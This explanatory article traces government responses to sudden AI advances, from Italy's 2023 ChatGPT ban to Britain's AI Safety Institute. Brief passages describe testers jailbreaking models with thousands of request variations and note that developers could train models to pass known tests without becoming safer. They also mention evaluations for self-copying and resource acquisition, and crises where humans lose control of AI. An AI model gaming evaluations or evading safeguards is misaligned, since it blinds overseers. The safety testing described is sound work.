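# How Governments Have Improvised Responses to Sudden Advances in AI

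## What an improvised response is and how its speed can be measured

Governments improvise a response when an artificial intelligence (AI) system turns out to do something officials had not prepared for. Officials have summoned executives, imposed temporary bans, set up task forces and asked companies for access to unreleased models. The current run of these responses began after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone with a browser, in November 2022. Private companies build nearly all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and choose when to release them, so governments tend to learn what a new model can do from its maker, the press or an incident.

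A *capability revelation* is the moment a government learns that an AI system can do something the government had not prepared for. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The revelation came that day for any government Anthropic had not already briefed.

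In an *improvised response*, officials use a body, procedure or legal interpretation that did not exist for that purpose when the surprise came. For example, British ministers created an AI taskforce in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A *standing arrangement* is a body, agreement, legal power or plan that was already in place. For example, British financial regulators and banks had a group that rehearsed emergencies together for years before it began to cover frontier AI.

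Standing bodies also improvise. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps others respond to cyberattacks, had to respond to a leak of its own credentials. A contractor had left dozens of them in a public code repository for almost six months, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA details lessons learned from GitHub credentials leak* reports that CISA had no playbook for that sort of leak and spent part of the early response writing one.

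Disaster researchers accept improvisation as part of responding to a disaster. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* takes up the sociologist Kathleen Tierney's argument that an event requiring no improvisation is probably not a disaster, though emergency managers have often seen improvisation as evidence of poor planning. *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management* (2007) describes improvisation as the near-simultaneous development and deployment of new procedures. This takes time because people have to develop a procedure before they can carry it out.

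### The crisis machinery that predates AI

Governments already had plans for handling emergencies when ChatGPT was released. Under *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis manual, a lead department runs the national response to most emergencies, and the Prime Minister's Office can activate COBR, a committee of ministers that makes urgent decisions collectively. The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016, written under a presidential directive on cyber incidents, according to CISA (2023). A draft update from December 2024 grades incidents on a six-level scale from white to black. It assigns investigation to the FBI and technical help to CISA, while a separate group coordinates the federal effort. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still described the update as a draft in November 2026. China's Emergency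 Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery, and a Chinese standards committee has adapted these four phases to AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Banking has the most practised arrangements. In Britain the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group joins the Bank of England and other financial authorities with the industry. It commissioned a cyber exercise in November 2018, which also rehearsed a separate executive group, with the Bank in the chair, through which authorities and firms talk during an incident, as Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019) describes. Its 2024 exercise supposed an infrastructure failure so bad that the whole sector had to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector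 resilience* (2024). When the group turned to frontier AI in June 2026, it could issue guidance to firms that already knew it. A

A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) summarises CMORG's warning that firms may have to fix software flaws in days instead of the weeks they used to take.

All these arrangements work best in the kinds of emergency their designers had in mind. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. In a pilot, they rated capabilities that governments would need in a range of AI crises. They judged that existing institutions could provide several of these at short notice in biological and cyber crises, but were weaker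 where humans had lost control of an AI system. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team supplied the ratings itself, so the result is little more than a plausible first guess.

### Six steps from surprise to record

Almost any government response can be divided into six steps: being told, getting access, assessing, deciding who is in charge, acting under a legal power, and recording and reviewing. Officials do not always take these steps in order, and they can skip some; for example, a minister can ban a product that nobody in government has tested.

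To be alerted, a government needs a contact, a named person or office that will pick up the message and pass it on. In the CISA leak, the security firm GitGuardian asked a journalist to help alert the agency. Incident-reporting laws only partly fill this gap. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the reporting triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm to have happened already. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A company that discovers a dangerous skill in its own laboratory before anyone is harmed would usually not have to report it under these triggers. By contrast, World Health Organization rules require a state to report even a single case of smallpox at once.

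Health officials can collect a sample from a patient, but officials who want to examine an unreleased AI model need the developer's consent or a power to compel it, because the model runs on computers that the company controls. They then have to settle which version they will see, whether its safeguards will be switched off, and who may read the results. Negotiating those terms from scratch can easily take longer than the first round of tests.

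A government needs skilled staff for the assessment itself. In the UK, the Cabinet Office begins by asking how serious the harm might be, how many sectors it touches and whether the lead department can cope. When the emergency is a new AI model rather than a flood, answering even the question about harm requires people who can test the model, or at least judge whether the company's own tests were any good.

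The government then has to put someone in charge, which is harder when the event isn't on its list of hazards. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler point out that Australia's framework assigns a minister and a coordinating department to each listed hazard, but the closest match for an AI incident is a cyber incident, an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these. Officials could still treat the case as a cyber incident, but they would bring in the wrong people.

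A government can hold a meeting or make a request without special legal power, but it needs a statute to issue an order. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers situations that may cause serious damage as well as those that already have, so ministers need not wait for harm to occur. The lead department has to draft the emergency regulations, according to the appendices to the UK government's *The Amber Book*. But the Act's national security provision covers only damage from war or terrorism. Lawyers would rather consider before an emergency whether a newly announced model capable of sophisticated hacking would qualify under that provision or the one on human welfare.

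The last step requires a written record. Secretaries take minutes at COBR and issue the agreed actions quickly, though they do not circulate the minutes to those who attended. CISA went further after its leak and published a postmortem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a checklist for comparing countries, lists post-incident reviews separately from emergency plans and exercises, which seems right because a government can have a good plan and never find out whether anyone followed it. Without a dated record, outsiders must reconstruct the sequence of events from company statements and press reports.

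### Response time and where the clock starts

Response time is the number of days from the day the capability was revealed to a named step, such as the first meeting, access to the model, published assessment or binding order. Each step has its own response time, so "the government responded in two days" means very little unless the reader knows which step it refers to.

The start date matters just as much. Suppose a company privately briefs a ministry on 3 March about a model that can break into hospital networks, and announces the model publicly on 24 March. The ministry's response time will be three weeks shorter if it is counted from the announcement instead of the briefing. Gaps of this length are not unusual.

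| Step | Date | Days from private briefing | Days from public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to the model | 17 March | 14 | −7 |
| First meeting of ministers | 26 March | 23 | 2 |
| First published assessment | 14 April | 42 | 21 |
| First binding order | 23 April | 51 | 30 |

Ministers met within two days of the announcement, but more than three weeks after the briefing. Measuring from the announcement also gives a negative time for access, because the ministry's testers had started a week earlier. The briefing is the correct starting point because that is when the government learned of the capability. It is also the date that outsiders are least likely to know, so published response times will often make the government look faster than it was.

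Public health officials already measure how quickly they respond to outbreaks. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, then one day to notify the responsible authority, and another seven to complete a set of early actions, such as deploying investigators and confirming the cause in a laboratory. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 events in five countries. Officials met the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%, but all three in only 27%.

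If the health definitions were applied to AI, detection would be the day a company's testers first record a dangerous skill, and notification would be the day the company tells an authority that can act on it. Briefing a science ministry with no power over the product would not count as notification. Response time starts at notification, so it leaves out any delay inside the company, just as a count from the day CISA heard of its leak would leave out the months when the credentials were publicly exposed.

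Preparation can reduce some of the delay. Bochner and colleagues cite Nigeria, where a standing fund for outbreak investigations cut the median time to respond from six days to two. Legal deadlines may also help. Thailand requires officials to report 13 dangerous diseases within three hours and to investigate within twelve. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) found that officials met the notification target in 95% of events involving dangerous diseases and the response target in 99%, compared with 73% and 83% across all 1,435 events. Officials would presumably respond quickly to a case of Ebola even without a legal deadline, so the deadlines may explain only part of the gap. Even in this well-organised system, staff complained that they had no standard source for the dates.

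### Why a fast response can still be a bad one

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues for faster institutions because governments would have less time to adapt to each advance if AI systems came to drive AI research. This is a good reason to measure how quickly governments respond, but it doesn't justify measuring only speed.

A quick first action does not guarantee that the rest of the response will be quick. In the study by Bochner and colleagues, officials took some action within a day in 80% of events but completed the full set of early actions within a week in fewer than half. First meetings are the easiest step to speed up and probably the least informative.

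A fast decision can also be wrong or wasteful. The Institute for Government notes that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the British government cushioned households against rising energy prices, but at a high cost, because it lacked the data to target the money at those who needed it. With AI, the missing data would more often be about the model itself. An order based on a misreading of a company's test results could deprive hospitals of a useful defensive tool while attackers could still use a rival product. *The Amber Book* advises officials to activate the central machinery when in doubt and stand it down later if necessary. That is sound advice for a meeting, which is easy to cancel, but not for a binding order, because customers may have lost a service, and a company its contracts, before anyone withdraws it.

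The absence of harm is even harder to interpret. If a government restricts a model and no attack follows in the next month, the order may have stopped one, software makers may have repaired the flaws in time, or nobody may have been planning an attack. Even in public health, where there are far more cases to compare, Bochner and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether faster responses are associated with less illness and fewer deaths. For AI, specific events provide better evidence, such as a blocked attempt in a company's logs or a flaw that engineers repaired before an attacker tried to use it.

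## After ChatGPT: a national ban, summoned executives and an emergency ruling, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview to gather feedback from a wide range of users, according to the company's own account in Tribunale di Roma (2026), a judgment of the civil court in Rome. OpenAI had not expected the chatbot to be so popular. It reportedly gained a million users in five days, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a note by the law firm William Fry.

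No agency in Europe or the United States was responsible for general-purpose chatbots. Regulators divided their work by sector or by type of harm. A consumer agency could pursue false advertising and a data protection authority could ask how a company handled personal information, but nobody had to approve a general-purpose product. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, but legislators were still negotiating it. The original draft also sorted AI systems by their intended use, and ChatGPT had no single intended use. A government that wanted to act quickly had to find an existing law that covered some part of the product.

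It is also hard to choose a date from which to measure how quickly governments responded. Software developers could already rent similar models from OpenAI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Officials were surprised mainly by how many people used the chatbot, which they learned over several weeks. Measuring from the release date is simplest, but it makes every government look slow.

### Italy's order of 30 March 2023

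On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data, including the titles of their conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Article 58(2)(f) allows an authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or for good. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds for the order:

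- OpenAI gave no privacy notice to users or to the people whose data it had collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting that data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes wrong, which breached the duty to keep personal data accurate.
- OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but nothing checked a user's age.

None of these grounds was the bug, and all four problems had presumably existed since launch day, so the Garante could have issued much the same order in December. It acted 10 days after the bug but 120 days after the release, and the longer figure is the fairer measure of how long the alleged violations went unaddressed. The Garante needed almost no time to get access to the model, because anyone could use ChatGPT. Its press release, in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, mentions tests that had confirmed the inaccuracies.

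The authority's four-member board normally takes such decisions. In urgent cases its president can act alone, but the measure lapses unless the board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The president, Pasquale Stanzione, used this power, and the board ratified the order on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain itself. Although the order did not mention switching ChatGPT off, OpenAI blocked access from Italy because a chatbot can hardly run without processing what people type into it.

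Both the statute and the urgent procedure were years old. The Garante improvised by using privacy law to halt a general-purpose chatbot, although it had already tried this approach in February 2023 with an order against Replika, a companion app.

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, spoke to the board by video on 5 April and asked in letters on 6 and 7 April for the order to be lifted. On 11 April the board replied with the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions, each with a deadline. OpenAI had to meet seven by 30 April. It had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and give people in Italy tools to object to that use and to have false statements about them corrected or erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely instead on their consent or on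 its own "legitimate interest". Users would also have to pass an age gate, which relied on the age they typed in. The ban would be suspended once OpenAI had met these seven conditions. The other two were a media campaign by 15 May and a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*), after 29 days of limited service. OpenAI also gave all European users a form for keeping their conversations out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. One national authority had therefore obtained a change across Europe within a month. But the Garante could make only demands that privacy law allowed, and none of its nine conditions concerned the model's capabilities, such as helping someone write malicious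 software.

### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued for another year and a half. The Garante asked OpenAI for more information in October 2023, opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and heard the company in April. It fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced the decision on 20 December, as reported in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It alleged, among other violations, that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach and had not run the media campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. According to ThePrint, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, while the Garante said it had taken the company's cooperation into account.

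By then the Garante had lost its authority over the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", when a company handles data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads any case against it. OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante sent Ireland its files on continuing violations. It kept the files on violations it considered complete before 15 February, arguing that the law in force when a violation occurred should decide who handles it.

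The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment before a final decision. The judge found no legal basis for treating completed violations differently from continuing ones. Doing so would also force a court to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority had been entitled to act. Other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

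The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. Three years after the emergency order, no court had ruled on that question in the Italian case. The Garante had already removed the fining decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The court annulled only the November 2024 decision that imposed the fine, not the earlier emergency order. It pointed out that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even in a cross-border case. The Garante also had 322 days between its first order and Ireland's recognition of the subsidiary. If it had finished the case in that time, OpenAI could not have won on this ground.

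### A European task force and its 406-day report

Before OpenAI had a recognised European base, every national authority could open its own case and reach its own conclusion. Sterling reported for Reuters that Spain had asked the EDPB to discuss ChatGPT, and that a source at one authority said agreeing on a common policy would take time. On 13 April 2023, two weeks after the Italian order, the EDPB's members created a task force to exchange information and cooperate on possible enforcement. The minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023) list the item under "AOB" (any other business).

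The task force could not give OpenAI orders or bind the national authorities. The EDPB defined its job only on 16 January 2024, nine months after creating it. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) describes that job as sharing information about national cases, coordinating the authorities' public statements and quickly identifying issues that needed a common approach. At the same meeting, 17 EU members voted to keep the task force's mandate limited to ChatGPT and 10 voted to extend it to other generative AI tools, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *89th Plenary meeting* (2024). The members also decided that the task force should publish a report.

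The report appeared on 23 May 2024, 406 days after the task force began but only 128 days after its members decided to publish one. The chair stressed that it was not an official report of the board. The minutes of the EDPB's *93rd Plenary meeting* (2024) describe its contents as preliminary views that did not prejudge any national investigation.

The most important of these views concerned legitimate interest, the legal basis OpenAI now claimed for training on personal data. It lets a company use personal data without consent if the company has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The task force applied the test separately to each stage, from collecting the training data to reusing what people typed. It suggested that safeguards, such as not collecting public social media profiles, could tip the balance in OpenAI's favour, but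 OpenAI had to prove that they worked. It also found that warning users about made-up answers was useful but did not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle, as William Fry explains.

These are sensible answers to hard questions, but they came late. Ireland had already been the lead authority for more than three months, so the gap the task force was created to bridge had largely closed for new cases. The task force's most practical product was probably a shared questionnaire, which let authorities ask OpenAI the same questions instead of drafting their own.

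In February 2025, days after the Garante acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, EDPB members agreed to extend the task force to AI enforcement generally. They had rejected that kind of extension 13 months earlier. They also decided to create a quick response team for urgent cases, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025).

### Washington's meeting and the voluntary commitments

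American officials, who had no general privacy law like the GDPR, began with a meeting. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and President Joe Biden joined them briefly. The meeting came 155 days after ChatGPT's release and 51 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model.

Officials asked the companies to behave responsibly and to follow two existing voluntary documents, the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework, according to the White House (2023). In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023), the vice president warned that AI could greatly increase threats to safety, privacy and democracy. The meeting created no obligations, though several developers agreed to let hackers test their models publicly at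 a conference that August.

Seven companies made more specific promises on 21 July, when they accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

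The commitments came quickly because companies could sign without waiting for Congress, but the terms were loose for the same reason. They did not specify how much testing was enough or assign a government body to check compliance. A company that publicly broke its word might have faced a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, but the commitments created no penalty of their own. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls them a bridge to government action and mentions an executive order already in preparation.

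### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty

On 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's release, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. Nine months later the agencies reported that they had completed every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The administration was describing its own work, and completing a task can mean little more than publishing a document.

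The order's most important provision for frontier models was a reporting duty. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report, within 90 days and then continuously, on any powerful model they were training or planned to train. Companies had to describe how they protected the training process and the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. The duty addressed the government's first problem, finding out that a dangerous model existed, but it did not let officials block a release.

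Until Commerce chose a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, it is trained on. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the line. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

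Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including those with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, which shows why officials wanted to know about the hardware too. In practice, training would take longer because real clusters run well below their theoretical speed.

A threshold based on computing power is well suited to early warning because a company can calculate how much it will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computing power only approximates capability, so a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

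The order's power to compel reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president secure supplies for national defence and also allows the government to survey companies about the industrial base. Some Republican politicians and business groups objected that Congress had not written the act to supervise software research. The administration could reply that the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that Commerce had long used it to collect information from industry. This is a fairly convincing argument for requiring companies to answer questions, but it would be a much weaker one for a power to license models.

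In late January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act to compel reports, roughly on the order's 90-day schedule. Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted 448 days. Congress had never enacted the reporting duty, so Trump could remove its basis without new legislation, though the act remained available to any later president.

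### The robocall ruling

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to tell them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed on 31 January that cloned voices should count as artificial. The commissioners agreed unanimously on 2 February, 12 days after the calls. The FCC published the ruling on 8 February, 18 days after the calls, and it took effect immediately.

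The FCC moved fast partly because the law and the enforcer already existed, so Congress did not have to pass anything and nobody had to set up an agency. But the same was true in several of the slower cases, so this does not fully explain its speed.

| Step | Date | Days from ChatGPT's release | Days from a nearer event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian emergency order | 30 March 2023 | 120 | 10, from the data leak |
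| European task force created | 13 April 2023 | 134 | 14, from the Italian order |
| White House meeting | 4 May 2023 | 155 | 51, from GPT-4's release |
| First voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | 233 | 129, from GPT-4's release |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 334 | 230, from GPT-4's release |
| FCC ruling published | 8 February 2024 | Not applicable | 18, from the calls |
| European task force report | 23 May 2024 | 540 | 420, from the Italian order |

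Existing laws let the Biden administration and the European authorities act without new legislation, but didn't make them act quickly. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which was more than 70 years old, and the Commerce Department, which was older still. The European authorities had the GDPR and years of experience enforcing it, and still needed more than a year to publish preliminary views.

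The size of the question each body faced seems to explain more. The FCC had to decide whether a cloned voice counted as an artificial one, which did not require testing a model, negotiating with a developer or coordinating with foreign authorities. The task force had to work out how a privacy law applied to a system trained on a large part of the internet, while its members pursued separate investigations. Italy's emergency order falls in between, because the Garante could identify a missing privacy notice quickly but needed far longer to establish whether the training was lawful.

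The FCC had also begun collecting arguments about AI calls before the fake Biden calls came. In November 2023 it opened an inquiry into how the 1991 act should apply to AI and unwanted calls, and by mid-January 26 state attorneys general had urged it to treat AI voices as artificial. The ruling came about twelve weeks after the inquiry opened.

Punishing those responsible took longer. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million in August 2024, and the FCC fined Kramer $6 million the following month. Kramer's fine was for disguising the number the calls came from, which a different law prohibits, so the FCC could have imposed it without the AI ruling. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

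That same month the Supreme Court weakened the ruling. In a case about unwanted faxes, it held that federal trial courts hearing private lawsuits under the 1991 act do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation. Judges in those courts can still agree with the FCC that a cloned voice is artificial, and the wording of the act makes that likely.

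## Britain's 2023 taskforce and the institutes that followed

The British government funded a new team in response to ChatGPT, whereas Italy's regulator applied an existing law. On 24 April 2023, 145 days after the chatbot's release, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks.

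The original plan was mostly about economic growth. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" AI capabilities. Donelan also promised to prioritise safety, partly so that the public and businesses would trust the technology enough to use it.

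By 18 June, when ministers named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair, the main task had become safety research ahead of an international summit that autumn. In September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November ministers handed its work on public services and British AI capability back to the technology department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The taskforce therefore took about six months to arrive at the narrow task people now associate with it.

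### Where the speed came from

Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, which was also chaired by a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister. The precedent was useful for organising a team, but the vaccine taskforce could sign contracts for the doses it wanted, whereas no AI company was selling governments the right to inspect an unreleased model.

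Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. This direct line probably mattered more than any other part of the design. Sunak obtained the first promises of access at a meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, before the taskforce had a chair. His office also gave up a senior official, Ollie Ilott, to run the team. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined the advisory board, so the researchers could reach people who knew about classified threats.

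The taskforce may have had little freedom from civil service rules. The UK government promised "agility and delegated authority" in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. But the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that it followed the same rules as the rest of government. The Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way, the technology department's top civil servant was accountable for the money, and new appointees faced the normal checks for conflicts of interest. Ministers had publicly earmarked £100 million for the team, which helped but did not exempt it from these controls.

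The taskforce also could not match what companies paid. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the top salary below senior leadership at £145,000, and many staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, had to sell his stake. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by May 2026, so a government that recruits an insider as chair may be asking that person to give up a very large sum.

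Hogarth published progress reports in the style of a start-up's updates to investors. The main number he tracked was his researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | None |
| September 2023 | Not published | Over 50 years | 6 named |
| October 2023 | Not published | 150 years | 11 |
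| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not published | Not published |

The one researcher in June was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join the department. Combined experience can make a team look stronger than it is, because a few senior recruits can raise the total greatly, and it doesn't show whether they stay. By February 2024, two of the researchers Hogarth had announced in 2023 had left or scaled back their role. Still, growing from one researcher to 23 in under eight months is fast for any government.

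Partners supplied skills the team did not yet have. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on cyber risks. The researchers first relied on the prime minister's data science team for computing power. The department and the University of Bristol were building Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips, but it was not ready when the taskforce started work.

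Hogarth also had a fixed deadline. His team had to demonstrate its first results at the summit, which was due to open on 1 November.

### From Bletchley to a permanent institute

At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, made a more practical agreement with AI companies. Government bodies would test the companies' next models before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. The agreement was voluntary in practice, though UKTN (2023) noted at the time that nobody had made clear whether it was binding.

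On the same day, 2 November, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), 192 days after announcing the £100 million. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, which addresses almost exactly the problem of capability revelations. It would test advanced models, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

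The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that AISI was not a regulator, would not declare any AI system safe and was not responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. AISI also received priority access to the new public supercomputers.

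### How companies gave access before release

Sunak announced on 12 June 2023 that the companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models. Officials had negotiated that wording without agreeing what it meant, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They did not know whether they would receive a copy of each model, run it on secure government computers or merely get a link to a company's server.

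British officials first asked AI companies for their model weights. Anyone who holds a model's weights can examine its internal workings and run it without the company. The companies refused, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might demand the same. The officials then realised they could run most of their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

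Companies could still watch the tests, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them without making it any safer. The companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, AISI agreed that its testers would not type classified information into the models. The testers used substitutes, such as questions about a harmless virus. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, argued that if a model can give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus, it can do the same for a dangerous one.

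AISI's testers also try to defeat a model's safeguards. They begin with direct requests and, if the model refuses, use software to send thousands of variations until one succeeds. They then tell the company what worked, and its engineers try to fix it before AISI tries again. The New York Times reported that the testers got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Even when the testers fail, that doesn't prove a safeguard is strong, since someone with more time might succeed. Irving similarly said that testers can find dangerous skills in a model but can't confidently rule them out.

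Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* on 5 February 2024 that testing of unreleased models had begun. This was 238 days after Sunak announced the companies' promise. Some of that time went into hiring staff and writing tests, so the companies' reluctance explains only part of the delay.

### Delays and missing powers

Members of Parliament soon doubted that the companies were keeping their word. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (May 2024), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern about suggestions that AISI could not get access to unreleased models. The committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release and to name any company that had refused access. By then, AISI had confirmed testing only one unreleased model, which it did not name.

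The record improved later that year. TIME reported that by January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sources told the magazine that the Gemini test had found no significant new risks. AISI keeps many results private, so it may have tested more than three before launch, but it may also have often studied products that the public could already use. Tests of released products can still help a government prepare, but not before the public has access.

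Another dispute followed the release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google published a first safety document for the model 22 days after the release and a fuller one on 28 April. The second mentioned outside testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether AISI had taken part. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. They could only sign an open letter, because no British law required the company to submit the model or identify its testers.

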